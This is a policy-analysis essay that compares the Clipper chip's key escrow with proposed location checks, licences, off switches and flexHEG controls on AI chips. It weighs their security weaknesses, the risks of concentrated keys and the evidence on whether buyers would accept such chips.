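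In 1995 Frankel and Yung, in *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*, described a way to hide which Clipper chip had encrypted a message. They put several chips on a circuit board and showed that a chip could decrypt a message even if its access field came from a different chip than the one that encrypted it, as long as both had the same session key. The field therefore did not prove which chip had encrypted the message. Investigators who relied on the chip number in the field might request an innocent person's key, and a criminal might use the number as a false alibi. The attack would have been harder with equipment like AT&T's telephone, where both devices contributed to the session key and an outsider could not choose it.

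Frankel and Yung also argued that two cooperating users could send each other fields made for a different session key. The fields would look genuine, but investigators who used them to decrypt the call would get only noise. The method worked at the speed of a live call and did not depend on the length of the checksum. Limiting failed attempts would not help, because the method involved none. Preventing it would have required the chips to authenticate the messages themselves as well as the field at the start, a heavy burden for live speech.

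In 2011, Blaze judged that escrow would have failed even with a stronger mechanism. The government would have had to protect a growing collection of keys that spies would want to steal, and Clipper required special hardware when software was making encryption almost free. He thought his paper might at most have hastened Clipper's end. His experiment is therefore much better evidence about whether a chip can control its owner than about why Clipper failed in the market.

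### Where the check takes place

Blaze traced the problem to the government's passive role in the exchange. Once customers had their chips, a wiretapper could only listen and had to rely on one user's chip to check the other's. A user could try thousands of false fields without anyone knowing.

Blaze's attack has no direct equivalent against a location check for an AI chip, because a server outside the owner's control takes part in every check. The server sends a new challenge each time, measures the delay itself and checks a digital signature that is far too long to guess. It would also record any long series of wrong answers.

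A smuggler would also have to make the chip appear to be in the right place at every check, for as long as officials cared where it was. A Clipper user needed only one false field per message. If the smuggled chip stopped replying, officials could investigate, although some honest owners' chips would also stop replying.

Offline licences and off switches resemble Clipper more closely, because the decisive check happens inside the chip. An owner who bypassed it could keep using the chip unmonitored. The licence provider might notice that renewal requests had stopped, but could not tell from this alone whether the owner had defeated the control, sold the chip or turned it off.

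### What CSET found about location checks

CSET's September 2026 report assessed location methods by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The following month, co-author Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that only timed location checks and physical inspections met all four standards. The alternatives included satellite navigation, video inspections, inventory software and having owners mail their chips to an inspector. All fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability.

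Feldgoise and his colleagues then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of the two methods that qualified. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed checks. If the model behind the scenarios is sound, this result strongly supports timed checks over inspections. It does not settle whether timed checks would find enough diverted chips to be worth having, and Feldgoise said the checks had serious limitations.

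CSET recommends using inspections to follow up leads from timed checks. It also recommends making one organisation responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several sales, so enforcement would not depend on every new owner reporting honestly.

Feldgoise sees the aim of enforcement as detecting and disrupting large smuggling rings, and he does not expect any system to end smuggling. He said nobody could know how many smugglers the added expense of location checks would deter. By one estimate, smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. At that scale, a check that missed many chips could still be useful if it exposed a few of the largest operations.

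### The owner has the chip

A location check fails if the owner can copy the chip's private key and reply from another machine. O'Gara and colleagues explain that chip security has mostly protected users from outsiders, whereas these controls have to withstand attacks by the users themselves. Some of those users may have a state's help.

The key that identifies an Nvidia chip is part of Confidential Computing, a set of features that keeps data private while the chip works on it. Nvidia says that advanced physical attacks are outside the scope of these features, according to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026). In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) conclude that an owner with the right equipment might be able to extract the key. They base this on published research into hardware attacks and do not demonstrate it on an AI chip.

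*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, is pessimistic about the current and next generations of AI chips. It draws on interviews with 18 experts and a review of how well similar security features had held up. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official certification. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and its competitor AMD's security technologies of this kind.

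Some of the causes are commercial. Extra security can make a chip slower or delay its release, and customers pay mainly for speed. Baker and colleagues also found that chip companies rarely invite leading outside laboratories to attack their products before sale. Security can improve with effort, as it has on the iPhone. In the early 2010s, owners could commonly get around Apple's software restrictions, but publicly known methods now work only on phones that have gone years without an update.

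Baker and colleagues focus mainly on treaties, under which a state might cheat with its own chips. A smuggling ring would usually have fewer resources than a state, so a feature too weak for a treaty might still be useful for export control. Baker and colleagues also acknowledge that the existing features may turn out to be secure enough.

A software update can't fix a mistake in the hardware, so correcting one would mean replacing the chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Clipper's makers would also have had to replace hardware to lengthen the checksum, but they had sold few devices.

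One alternative is to put the security in a separate device that monitors the AI chip from outside. Engineers could design the device for security alone, and owners could add some versions to existing chips. Baker and colleagues think this avoids many of the compromises of building security into an AI chip, although the device would also need protection from the owner.

### Identifying a chip without a secret key

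Tee and Happel suggest that a server could recognise a chip by the physical differences that manufacturing leaves in every chip, so there would be no key to steal. In their test, different parts of a chip race to add one to a shared counter, and the order in which they do so varies from chip to chip. Before each chip was sold, officials would record its results for many starting numbers. During a location check, the server would choose one of those numbers that it had not used before and compare the chip's result with the record.

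Tee and Happel tried this on 24 Nvidia H200 chips rented from a cloud service. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. When they ran the test twice and used the better match, they identified every chip correctly. The result is promising, but a real system would have to tell apart hundreds of thousands of chips. They have also not yet shown that a chip's results stay the same as it ages, when it is moved, or when its temperature changes.

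Timing is harder still, because a location check measures delays in milliseconds and each run of the test took about 2.9 seconds. If the running time varied by 1%, the uncertainty would be 29 milliseconds. Light can travel about 4,350 km and back in that time, more than twice the distance from Singapore to Hainan. Tee and Happel recognise that the running time has to be very consistent, and that an owner must not be able to produce the answer faster than expected or without the chip.

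Finding out what a chip is doing is similarly difficult. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic. But the users had no reason to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the software on people who disguise their work. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* concludes that the AI chips now on sale have no trustworthy way to monitor their own use.

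### How much protection is enough

Whether a chip can enforce a rule against its owner depends on who the owner is. O'Gara and colleagues classify opponents by how much they will spend and how much they mind getting caught. A large cloud company, for example, would have a lot to lose if its supplier or the government discovered that it had tampered with its chips. A smuggling ring might spend more on an attack, but it would still need secrecy to buy the next shipment. A government that already had the chips it wanted might not care if it were caught.

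They also distinguish several strengths of protection. Tamper-evident hardware does not prevent an attack, but it lets an inspector quickly see that one has happened. Tamper-resistant hardware makes an attack too expensive for some opponents. Tamper-proof hardware would have to defeat every opponent who mattered, and they doubt anyone can guarantee this.

Expense alone could deter some smugglers. If an attack cost $20,000 per chip, it would add two-thirds to the price of a $30,000 H100. But this deterrent works only if the attacker has to pay that for every chip. Blaze's program cost almost nothing to copy, and an attacker who found a software flaw in a modern control could similarly exploit it on thousands of chips at little extra cost.

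Stronger physical protection would also burden honest owners. A sealed enclosure has to let out the heat of a chip that uses hundreds of watts, and it keeps technicians from making repairs. Most earlier research was on small, low-power devices such as smart cards, so engineers would have to adapt it. False alarms could be a serious problem in a large data centre. If each enclosure gave one false alarm every 1,000 years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would still have about two a week. Each could interrupt a training run, and if the enclosure responded by erasing the chip's keys, the owner might lose the chip.

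Ansari argues that governments should aim for tamper-evident hardware and compares this to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material. This is more realistic than aiming for a chip that nobody can defeat, but someone must be able to inspect the hardware. Inspectors could visit a data centre in Malaysia if its government agreed, but they could not check a chip for tampering once a smuggler had taken it to China. Officials would then have to rely on the chip's failure to respond from Malaysia, and a smuggler who had copied its key could fake that response.

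## Who holds the keys, and what if they are stolen or misused?

In 1997, eleven cryptographers and computer scientists published a detailed technical criticism of key escrow. They included Blaze and Whitfield Diffie, who co-invented the key exchange that AT&T's telephone used. By then the government had moved from Clipper to broader "key recovery" schemes, in which private companies might hold the keys. The revised edition of *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, & Trusted Third Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1998) concluded that changing who held the keys would not remove the main dangers.

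Any escrow system needs one or more secrets that someone must protect for years and still be able to use at short notice. A company can keep a spare key to its own files in a bank's safe deposit box. Governments wanted keys within two hours, day or night, without the owner's knowledge, so a custodian could not rely on such slow precautions.

### Risks of escrow and risks of a particular design

Some of the risks that Abelson and colleagues identified come with any system that gives a third party secret access to data. Such a system adds a second way into the data, which the owner does not control. The third party's employees can misuse this access, and a thief who breaks in once can take many people's keys.

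Escrow also removes a protection called forward secrecy. If two telephones discard their session key after a call, a thief cannot steal it from them later. Clipper telephones also discarded the key, but they had already sent an encrypted copy in the access field, so anyone who recorded the call could decrypt it years later with the right keys.

Other risks came from the scale and speed that governments wanted. The United States had more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies. For each request, a custodian would have to confirm the officer's identity, check the legal authority and its dates, find the right key, send it securely and record what had happened. Doing all this within two hours would leave little time to investigate anything suspicious. Abelson and colleagues also pointed out that a thief who stole an officer's digital signature key could forge requests for other people's keys instead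 of breaking into the store.

How much a thief could decrypt depended on the system's design. In the simplest design, every user's equipment encrypts its session keys with a single public key belonging to the custodian. Anyone who steals the matching private key can decrypt everything, which Abelson and colleagues called a single point of failure. Giving each user a separate key limits the damage but makes the system more complicated and expensive.

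They made a strong case about what a custodian would have to protect, but did not estimate how likely a theft was. They also left it to others to weigh the risks against the benefits to the police.

### What splitting the unit key achieved

Clipper was better protected than the simplest design, because each chip had its own unit key and neither escrow agent's half was useful alone. Denning and Smid describe further separations. The escrow agents never had the family key, and the officials who held it never held halves of unit keys. The agents' officers could load a key into the government's decryption machine but could not use the machine to listen. Each half took up 10 bytes and each chip number 4, so one agent's records for the 9,000 telephones that the government planned to buy would have come to about 126 kilobytes, less than a tenth of the capacity of an ordinary 1.44-megabyte floppy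 disk. Because a collection that small was easy to carry away, it had to be protected by safes, encryption and two-person rules.

Splitting a key protected it only while the halves were apart. They were combined first in the workstation that programmed the chip and later in the decryption machine, where the whole key could decrypt all of a suspect's calls, past and future. Abelson and colleagues warned that, even with splitting, attackers could always target the system that reassembles a key or the reassembled key itself.

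The encryption of the stored key halves had a less obvious weakness. To use one telephone's key, the escrow officers also brought the numbers that unlocked all the halves from the same programming session. A compromised decryption machine could have kept those numbers. A thief would still have needed the other disks, but encryption would no longer have protected the halves stored on them.

Carrying the disks by hand was slow but hard to attack remotely. The planned electronic system would have stored the key halves on computers. Denning and Smid expected digital signatures and encryption to protect the halves in transit, but outsiders would still have had a network to attack.

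A successful attack at any of a few points in the Clipper system could have exposed many keys or one person's entire calling history, even though no single key opened every call.

### The secrets behind AI chip controls

AI chips probably already depend on a secret key held by their maker. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion to the flexHEG proposal, explains that makers of consumer devices usually sign software updates with a private key, and the devices reject updates without a valid signature. If a chip maker does the same, someone who stole its key could sign malicious software for all its chips. A new control should therefore be judged by how much it adds to this existing risk.

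| System | What must be protected | Who has it | What a thief could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper | Family key and both halves of the unit keys | Family key agents and two escrow agencies | Decrypt calls, including old recordings |
| Location verification | Each chip's private signing key | The chip | Send false reports for that chip |
| Offline licensing and off switches | Key that signs licences | Licence provider or authoriser | Run chips without permission, or stop them by destroying every copy of the key |
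| Adjustable cluster limits | Authority to change the limit | Regulator or another authorised party | Raise the limit, or lower it and break up honest owners' clusters |
| FlexHEG with compulsory updates | Keys that sign updates | The parties that approve the rules | Install new rules, including ones that block chips |

Location verification doesn't require anyone outside the chip to hold a copy of its private key. Abelson and colleagues made a similar point in 1998 about the organisations that certify people's public keys, which, unlike escrow agents, never learn their users' secrets. If thieves steal a certifier's own key, they can forge certificates but cannot read the users' messages.

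A thief who extracted a chip's signing key could make the chip appear to be in Malaysia when it was in China. The theft would not reveal old data, because the key only signs messages. But Nvidia's chips also use this key for their Confidential Computing features, so a thief might use it to persuade a customer that an unsafe machine was protected. That danger exists even without a location check, but a check would give smugglers another reason to extract keys.

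A careless design could bring back a central store of secrets. A manufacturer might keep copies of the private keys after installing them, although the check doesn't need the copies. The method that Tee and Happel tested, which recognises a chip by its physical differences, needs a central record of each chip's expected answers. A thief with that record might be able to impersonate the chip. The export bureau's list of chip locations would also attract spies, even though it would contain no keys.

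In Petrie's design for an off switch, a chip runs only while it keeps receiving signed permission. Someone who stole a copy of the signing key could sign unlimited permissions and keep every chip that accepted them running, but the key would not by itself let them switch chips off. To do that, they would have to stop the authoriser from signing, for instance by taking over its service. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the key, the chips would stop for good once they used up the permission they already had.

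A stolen signing key would be more dangerous if the switch worked by a signed "stop" command, because the thief could disable any chip that received the command. Smugglers could keep their chips from receiving it, so most of the victims would be honest owners.

Losing keys would also have mattered much less with Clipper than with an off switch in AI chips. If both escrow agencies had lost their records, investigators could not have decrypted calls, but the telephones would have kept working. An authoriser who loses the key to an off switch puts the chips' owners out of business. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, which reduces the risk of loss but gives thieves more copies to steal.

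A stolen key could be hard to cancel. Petrie would build the matching public key permanently into each chip's circuits so that attackers couldn't substitute their own. But the authoriser then seems to have no way to make chips already sold reject a stolen key. Petrie suggests using a different key for each batch of chips. If a manufacturer divided a million chips into 100 batches, one stolen key would unlock only 10,000 chips, but the authoriser would have to keep all 100 keys safe.

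Petrie also describes alternative security blocks that would still work if someone broke the usual signature methods. In one version, the authoriser has a copy of 10,000 secret bits stored in each block. For a million chips with 1,000 such blocks each, the list would come to:

10,000 × 1,000 × 1,000,000 = 10^13 bits, or 1.25 terabytes

The keys fit on one disk drive. This would be a central key store much like Clipper's, except that a thief could use it to run chips but not to read anyone's data.

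A thief who collected enough FlexHEG signing keys could install new rules on every device that took the update. If updates were compulsory, owners could not postpone a malicious one, as they usually can with ordinary software. Since FlexHEG's guarantee processor can inspect nearly everything that enters or leaves the AI chip, a malicious update might make it copy out a company's models or data as well as block the company's work. Of the proposed controls, FlexHEG comes closest to posing the threat to private information that Clipper did.

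### Misuse by the people in charge

Good locks and split keys do little to prevent misuse by people entitled to use the keys. Neither of Clipper's escrow agents had to see a court order, so a false certification would have satisfied both. The Justice Department planned to audit releases afterwards, which might have discouraged abuse but could not have undone it. Secrecy made abuse harder to catch because, as Abelson and colleagues noted, key owners are normally the first to notice misuse of their keys.

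An official who misused a location check would learn much less. Petrie and colleagues argue that flexHEG devices used only to verify claims would give states no new coercive power, and that a determined state can already carry out extensive surveillance. They are right that a report cannot stop a chip, but a ready-made reporting system makes surveillance easier, and a government might use it on companies it would not otherwise have watched.

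*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third part of the flexHEG study, says that chip owners would always know what they were verifying and could refuse an illegal demand. However, it is describing a voluntary arrangement. If the law required verification, a company that refused might have to defend itself in court or lose access to chips.

A government that controls chip licences could put political pressure on a company or a foreign country by ignoring its renewal requests, so that its chips stop working when the licences expire. The government would not need to break into anything, and it could call the delay an administrative problem. The flexHEG study acknowledges that governments could abuse licences for individual devices.

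A location lock, which stops a chip from working unless it can prove it is in a permitted place, carries some of the same danger. The operator of the landmark servers could ignore requests from one owner's chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest making requests anonymous so that the operator could not single out an owner, but they note that the operator might then ignore all anonymous requests. They also suggest letting chips accept landmarks run by several states.

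NIST answered fears of a later ban on other encryption by noting in the Federal Register (1994) that the Clipper standard was voluntary, but that policy could not bind a later administration. The Attorney General set the procedures for releasing keys, so a successor could have changed them without a vote in Congress. The chip itself was harder to change. Even if officials had given more people access to its keys, they could not have added a new function to a telephone already in use.

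An AI chip that accepts compulsory updates has no such limit. The flexHEG study describes how states could approve a rule that slows down a type of chip or model used mainly by one rival, perhaps to force it to share its technology. David Dalrymple, who conceived flexHEG, at first wanted permanent limits on future rules, so that no update could require chips to report to the authorities. He and the other flexHEG designers now think this is probably infeasible, at least in early versions. Programmers would have to define forbidden behaviour exactly, in software that nobody could correct later. Whoever controls the rules might also refuse to accept such limits.

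A more modest safeguard is a set of uses that no one can take away. For example, small clusters could keep running whatever happened to the rest of the rules. This would protect universities and small companies better than large AI developers. If the guarantee had a loophole, nobody could force owners to install a fix.

### Requiring several parties to approve

FlexHEG's main protection against theft and abuse is to divide the authority to change the rules. Each device would have a list of approved signers and would install an update only after verifying signatures from enough different signers on the list.

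This improves on Clipper's split key in two ways. Clipper's halves combined into a key that investigators could reuse, while a flexHEG signature approves only one update and the signers never combine their private keys. Clipper's two agencies also belonged to the same administration and had to comply with a proper request, whereas if the United States and China both had to approve a rule, each would have reason to examine what the other wanted.

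But requiring more signatures also makes it easier to block approval. Suppose that *n* parties can sign and that *k* signatures are necessary. A thief must steal *k* keys to approve something, while *n* − *k* + 1 parties can block it by refusing. With five parties, the choices include:

| Signatures needed | Keys a thief must steal | Refusals that block approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
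| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring many parties to sign a new rule is fairly safe, because the old rule stays in force if they disagree. But when a chip needs a licence to keep running, a refusal to sign can stop the chip. Petrie proposes that several parties should have to cooperate to sign licences, so that a thief would have to rob more than one of them. The flexHEG study proposes that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, so that no state could disable a chip unless all the others agreed. Petrie's arrangement protects better against theft and the flexHEG arrangement protects better against political shutdowns, but no number of required signatures gives the strongest protection against both.

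The problem is harder if flexHEG devices stop working when their current rules expire, because a state could refuse to sign the next update until the others met its demands. The study proposes requiring every approver's signature for new rules but only a majority's to extend the old ones. With three approvers, two could still pressure the third by jointly refusing an extension. If one signature were enough for an extension, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly keep the old ones running in its own data centres.

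In the worst case, a state that had found a way around the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign updates for everyone else's, leaving it the only one able to use its chips freely. Thieves with enough keys could also make their control permanent, because an update can change the list of approved signers. Dividing authority makes these outcomes harder to bring about, but only as long as the parties remain independent and protect their keys separately.

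### Which controls share Clipper's weakness

Nvidia's warning about single points of failure does not apply to a location check that only reports where a chip is, provided that private keys stay inside the chips. Such a check has no central store of keys that a thief could use to read users' data or stop their chips. A location lock would change this because the chips would depend on whoever ran the landmarks.

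The warning applies better to licensing and off switches. Both concentrate authority as Clipper did, though the main danger to owners is losing the use of their chips, not their privacy. The same is true of cluster limits if someone can change the limit remotely. FlexHEG with compulsory updates could threaten both privacy and use, so stolen keys or a corrupt approver would do the most harm there. Its requirement for several independent signatures is a much stronger safeguard than Clipper's two agencies, but so far it is only a proposal.

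## Will buyers refuse a chip with a government feature?

Few people outside the government ever had to decide whether to trust Clipper's escrow agents, because few bought AT&T's telephone. The phone was the only full product any company built on the standard, so its sales are the main evidence of how customers reacted to escrow.

### What the telephone cost and who bought it

AT&T announced the device in September 1992 at $1,195. Gizmodo's *The Short Life and Humiliating Death of the Clipper Chip* (2023) gives the original price as $1,295, but AT&T's announcement is the better source for the launch price. The higher price is correct for 1995, when Garfinkel reviewed a Clipper model for Wired in *Big Brother Calling*.

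The sales figures conflict. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study Congress ordered, says AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 units by early 1996. Another estimate is about 17,000 by the autumn of 1995. Total sales cannot fall, so at least one of these figures is wrong. Both include versions of the device without a Clipper chip.

The government bought most of them on any of these figures, if it carried out the plan that Sessions described in February 1993 and took 9,000:

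| Total sales | Government's share | Units left for everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90% | 1,000 |
| 15,000 | 60% | 6,000 |
| 17,000 | 53% | 8,000 |

Later accounts agree with the plan, which is not itself a record of purchases. The National Research Council found that the model with only a Clipper chip had been bought mainly by government customers, and AT&T told Garfinkel that its customers were mostly federal, state and local governments. According to the higher estimate, the FBI bought 9,000 Clipper units, and most of the others were exportable versions that went to Venezuela and several Middle Eastern countries. That would leave fewer than 4,000 for all other buyers, including American companies, for which AT&T had designed the device.

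The government hoped its order would start a market. But most of the units it bought sat unopened in storage for more than ten years, according to Blaze's caption to his photograph *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*. AT&T eventually sold the division that made them.

Escrow did better where users had no choice. In its second request to suppliers, the NSA asked for 750,000 Fortezza cards, the computer version of the system, for a Defense Department message network that might have two million users by 2005. Netscape and Oracle planned to support the card in some of their software, but in 1996 the National Research Council could not tell whether private customers would want it.

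### How many people objected

The reasons in the hostile comments that NIST received on the draft standard in 1993 are more useful than the total, because they show how often people objected to the cost:

| Objection | Industry organisations (of 22) | Individuals (of 276) |
|---|---|---|
| The government had not explained how escrow would work | 19 | 213 |
| The cipher was secret | 15 | 193 |
| The system might infringe individual rights | 10 | 199 |
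| American firms would become less competitive abroad | 8 | 28 |
| The standard met no need that users had | 4 | 17 |
| Software would be more useful and cheaper than a chip | 4 | 7 |
| The escrow system or the equipment would cost too much | 2 | 9 |

Far more of these replies objected out of distrust than over cost, though organised campaigning inflated the gap. NIST found that over 80% of them repeated points made by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had collected most of the replies. Those points included the first three objections in the table. The respondents were also commenting on a government policy, not deciding whether to spend $1,200 on a telephone.

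In January 1994, experts in cryptography and computer security signed a letter against Clipper. More than 50,000 people responded to an electronic petition that followed, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigned against the chip. That is about three people for every telephone device AT&T had sold by late 1995, but the respondents had chosen to take part, and most already used the Internet when few Americans did.

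A Time/CNN poll of 1,000 Americans in March 1994 came closer to measuring general opinion. Two-thirds thought it more important to protect the privacy of telephone calls than to preserve police wiretaps. After the pollsters told them about Clipper, 80% opposed it. Most respondents had probably heard little about the chip before, so their answers about it would have depended on how the pollsters described it.

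Opposition on this scale made Clipper a political problem for the administration, but most of the people who objected would never have bought an encrypted telephone. Some buyers may not have known about the escrow. The National Research Council reported that AT&T made no secret of the Clipper chip but did not feature it in its product literature, so customers had to know enough to ask a well-informed sales representative about it.

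### Four reasons not to buy

The FBI saw early that distrust could make the chip fail. Sessions's briefing said that the escrow procedures had to be flawless and to "create a strong perception" that they were. A cautious company had reason to hesitate, since it was buying the device to keep its calls secret and someone else would have the key. Garfinkel advised people to avoid the device if the FBI might be interested in them, but to consider it if they worried about crooks, corporate spies or foreign governments. By that reasoning, Clipper should have suited most of the companies AT&T hoped to sell to.

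The device's $1,295 price put off customers whether or not they trusted the government. Blaze, in his caption, blames both the price and escrow. But the escrow feature did not make the device expensive. AT&T had told the FBI that a unit would cost about $1,000 with either the older DES cipher or Clipper. Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip* gives the initial price of a programmed chip as $26, which is 2% of the device's price.

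An encrypted call required a device at both ends. A company with ten offices would have spent $12,950 to put one in each, and its managers still could not have made an encrypted call to a customer or a bank that did not have one. A product like this is least useful to its first buyers because few other people own one yet.

Not every pair of AT&T's devices would work together, either. The National Research Council lists four models:

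| Model | Ciphers it contained |
|---|---|
| C | Clipper only |
| F | A cipher weak enough to export |
| P | The exportable cipher and one that AT&T could not export |
| S | All three |

According to the Council's own list, models C and F had no cipher in common, and neither did C and P. This contradicts its claim that all the models could communicate because two devices would settle on a shared cipher at the start of a call. Only someone with model S could have made an encrypted call to an owner of any other model. An American office with the Clipper-only model, for example, could not have made an encrypted call to a foreign branch with the export model.

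The device was also a little awkward to use. Garfinkel found the sound generally clear, but two devices took about 15 seconds to set up an encrypted call. A 0.3-second delay in each direction then made the conversation feel like an old transatlantic call.

The fourth problem was competition from software. Once a company has written an encryption program, it can make more copies for almost nothing, but every additional Clipper user needed a $26 chip.

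### Would the economics alone have sunk it?

Blaze thinks the market would never have accepted special hardware for encryption when software was making it almost free, even if the government had solved the trust problems and fixed the technical flaws.

His argument is strongest for computers, where software could do the same job as the Capstone chip. If buyers chose software instead, the government could not easily add escrow to it. NIST acknowledged in 1994 that secure escrow was hard to build in software because users can change it, and it had asked the software industry for help the previous August. For example, a user could remove the part of the program that sent the access field.

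But the cheap alternatives were not yet very good. The best known was Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting e-mail that Philip Zimmermann had written. Jarvis and Martin interviewed people from both sides of the escrow dispute for *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, and their interviewees agreed that PGP was too difficult for most users. These included Dorothy Denning, who had defended Clipper, and Mitch Kapor, who co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation. So in the mid-1990s free software was more a threat to Clipper's future than a competitor already taking its customers.

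The argument is weaker for telephones. An ordinary 1993 telephone could not run encryption software, so a customer who wanted to encrypt calls on one needed a separate device. AT&T's original DES model cost about the same as the Clipper model, and both needed a matching device at the other end of the call. Free software cannot explain why customers who were willing to buy a device did not buy the one with Clipper in it.

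AT&T recalled the DES models of its encrypted telephone after the Clipper announcement, so buyers' distrust of escrow could not be tested fairly by selling the two versions side by side. The non-escrowed versions it released later also sold poorly, with at most a few thousand buyers, and by 1997 no other company had brought out an encrypted telephone for the mass market. Demand at that price was probably small with or without escrow. Distrust reduced it further, but nobody can say by how much.

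### The foreign customers whom industry feared losing

Jarvis and Martin asked why the government gave up the whole escrow policy after Clipper had already failed as a product. Early in 2021 they interviewed 11 of the 55 people they had approached. The interviewees included former officials, industry figures and campaigners. Jarvis and Martin concluded that the deciding factor was probably industry's argument that escrow would make American companies lose their foreign customers.

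Some of the best evidence of industry's influence comes from officials who had no commercial reason to exaggerate it. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the Clinton administration's committee on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". Denning agreed that it may have mattered most. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, was the only one who said he had not seen industry as a big influence. He thought court rulings and public anger about privacy had done more. Eleven people's memories after more than twenty years are not conclusive, but few other sources could show what persuaded the officials.

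The interviews are much weaker evidence that industry was right. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer from 1992 to 1994, said that "nobody looked too closely" at the claim that foreigners would refuse escrowed products. He thought a compromise might have worked, such as selling an escrowed product in Turkey with the keys held there and released only by Turkish courts, though he added that "nobody relies on [the] NSA for market studies."

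There was good evidence that foreign customers wanted strong encryption and could get it outside the United States. A software trade group counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones in 1993. In 1998 a committee advising the president found that many business customers would not buy software without encryption, and that German, Swiss, Canadian, Russian and Israeli firms had gained from the American export rules. Diffie and Landau (2000) note in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that the typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad.

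This evidence shows what happened when American companies could not offer strong encryption. It doesn't show how foreign buyers would have reacted to Clipper, which offered strong encryption but gave the US government access to the keys. The National Research Council thought foreign governments were highly unlikely to buy Clipper devices for their own secrets, since the US had announced that it had this access. Foreign companies might have been less concerned about it.

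AT&T's exports are slight evidence that some buyers would refuse a chip with a government feature. Blaze's caption says the exportable model used a 40-bit cipher that someone had described to him as embarrassingly weak. According to Diffie and Landau, an ordinary personal computer in 1992 could break 40-bit encryption in about a month. From 1994, US policy allowed Clipper to be exported to most countries. If the buyers in Venezuela and the Middle East could have had it, they chose a cipher that almost anyone could break over one that only the US government could. But they may not have known how weak the cipher was, or AT&T may never have offered them Clipper.

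Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland openly opposed key escrow in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, while France supported it. The OECD's 1997 guidelines did not endorse key escrow, and that October the European Commission warned that people who feared monitoring might stay off the Internet. After that, American companies had little hope of selling the same escrowed product everywhere.

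### Why AI chips are easier to sell

Hardly anyone needed an encrypted telephone. A company could keep using ordinary telephones, as nearly all did, and discuss sensitive matters in person. Training a large AI model, however, requires a great many AI chips, and software cannot replace them. Better training methods can reduce the number needed, and a company can rent chips instead of buying them, but someone still has to buy the hardware.

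A location check does not need a matching device either. The chip replies to a landmark server, and it works just as well for its owner whether or not anyone else's chips have the feature. The first buyer therefore gets the full benefit of the chip, unlike the first buyer of a Clipper telephone. Limits on cluster size are an exception, because in some designs chips do not exchange data with chips that cannot identify themselves. An owner might then be unable to combine new chips with older ones.

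The check would also be cheap. Avellar and Grunewald's highest estimate for running the servers was $12.5 million a year. Spread over a million chips, that is $12.50 each, or about 0.04% of the $30,000 that an H100 might cost. A sealed enclosure or thousands of added security circuits would cost more, and nobody will know how much until manufacturers have built them.

Low cost alone would not make the feature acceptable, because the Clipper chip was also a small part of the price of AT&T's device. How much the customer wants the rest of the product matters more. Clipper's customers paid over $1,000 mainly for secrecy, which escrow weakened. Someone who buys an AI chip is paying mainly for computing power, which a location check does not reduce. An off switch is more like Clipper, because it makes the computing power depend on someone else's permission.

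Some customers already accept location software when it is optional. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool covers over ten times as many chips as there were telephones in the FBI's planned order. This suggests that the technique itself does not deter buyers. It is weaker evidence of how they would react if the US government received the results, and the figure does not include customers who declined the tool.

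### China's accusation against the H20

Nvidia's H20 comes closest to a modern case of buyers turning away from a chip over a suspected government feature. Nvidia designed it for China, reducing its performance to meet American export limits. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and claimed that American experts had said Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained either.

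Nvidia denied the charge, and the following week it published David Reber's post on Clipper.

The timing suggests that the accusation did not cause the collapse in H20 sales in 2025. In April, the US government began requiring a licence to export the chip to China. Nvidia, which had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended that month, took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it no longer needed. It sold no H20s to customers in China in the next quarter, which ended on 27 July, four days before the regulator's summons.

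The accusation could only have affected the recovery in sales. Washington began granting licences in August, yet H20 sales in the quarter that ended in October came to only about $50 million. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors that large orders had not come because of geopolitical issues and stronger competition in China. In October Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive, said its share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero.

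Distrust may have contributed to those missing orders, but Chinese companies were not free to decide for themselves. In August the authorities reportedly urged them to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September the internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. China also wants its own manufacturers, such as Huawei, to replace American suppliers, and a warning about backdoors would serve that policy by discouraging orders for Nvidia chips, whether or not officials believed it.

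Chinese demand for Nvidia's chips was also strong enough to support the large smuggling trade of 2024 and 2025, while the Chinese government was becoming more hostile to American hardware. The estimate of that trade combines both years, so it cannot show whether demand fell after July 2025.

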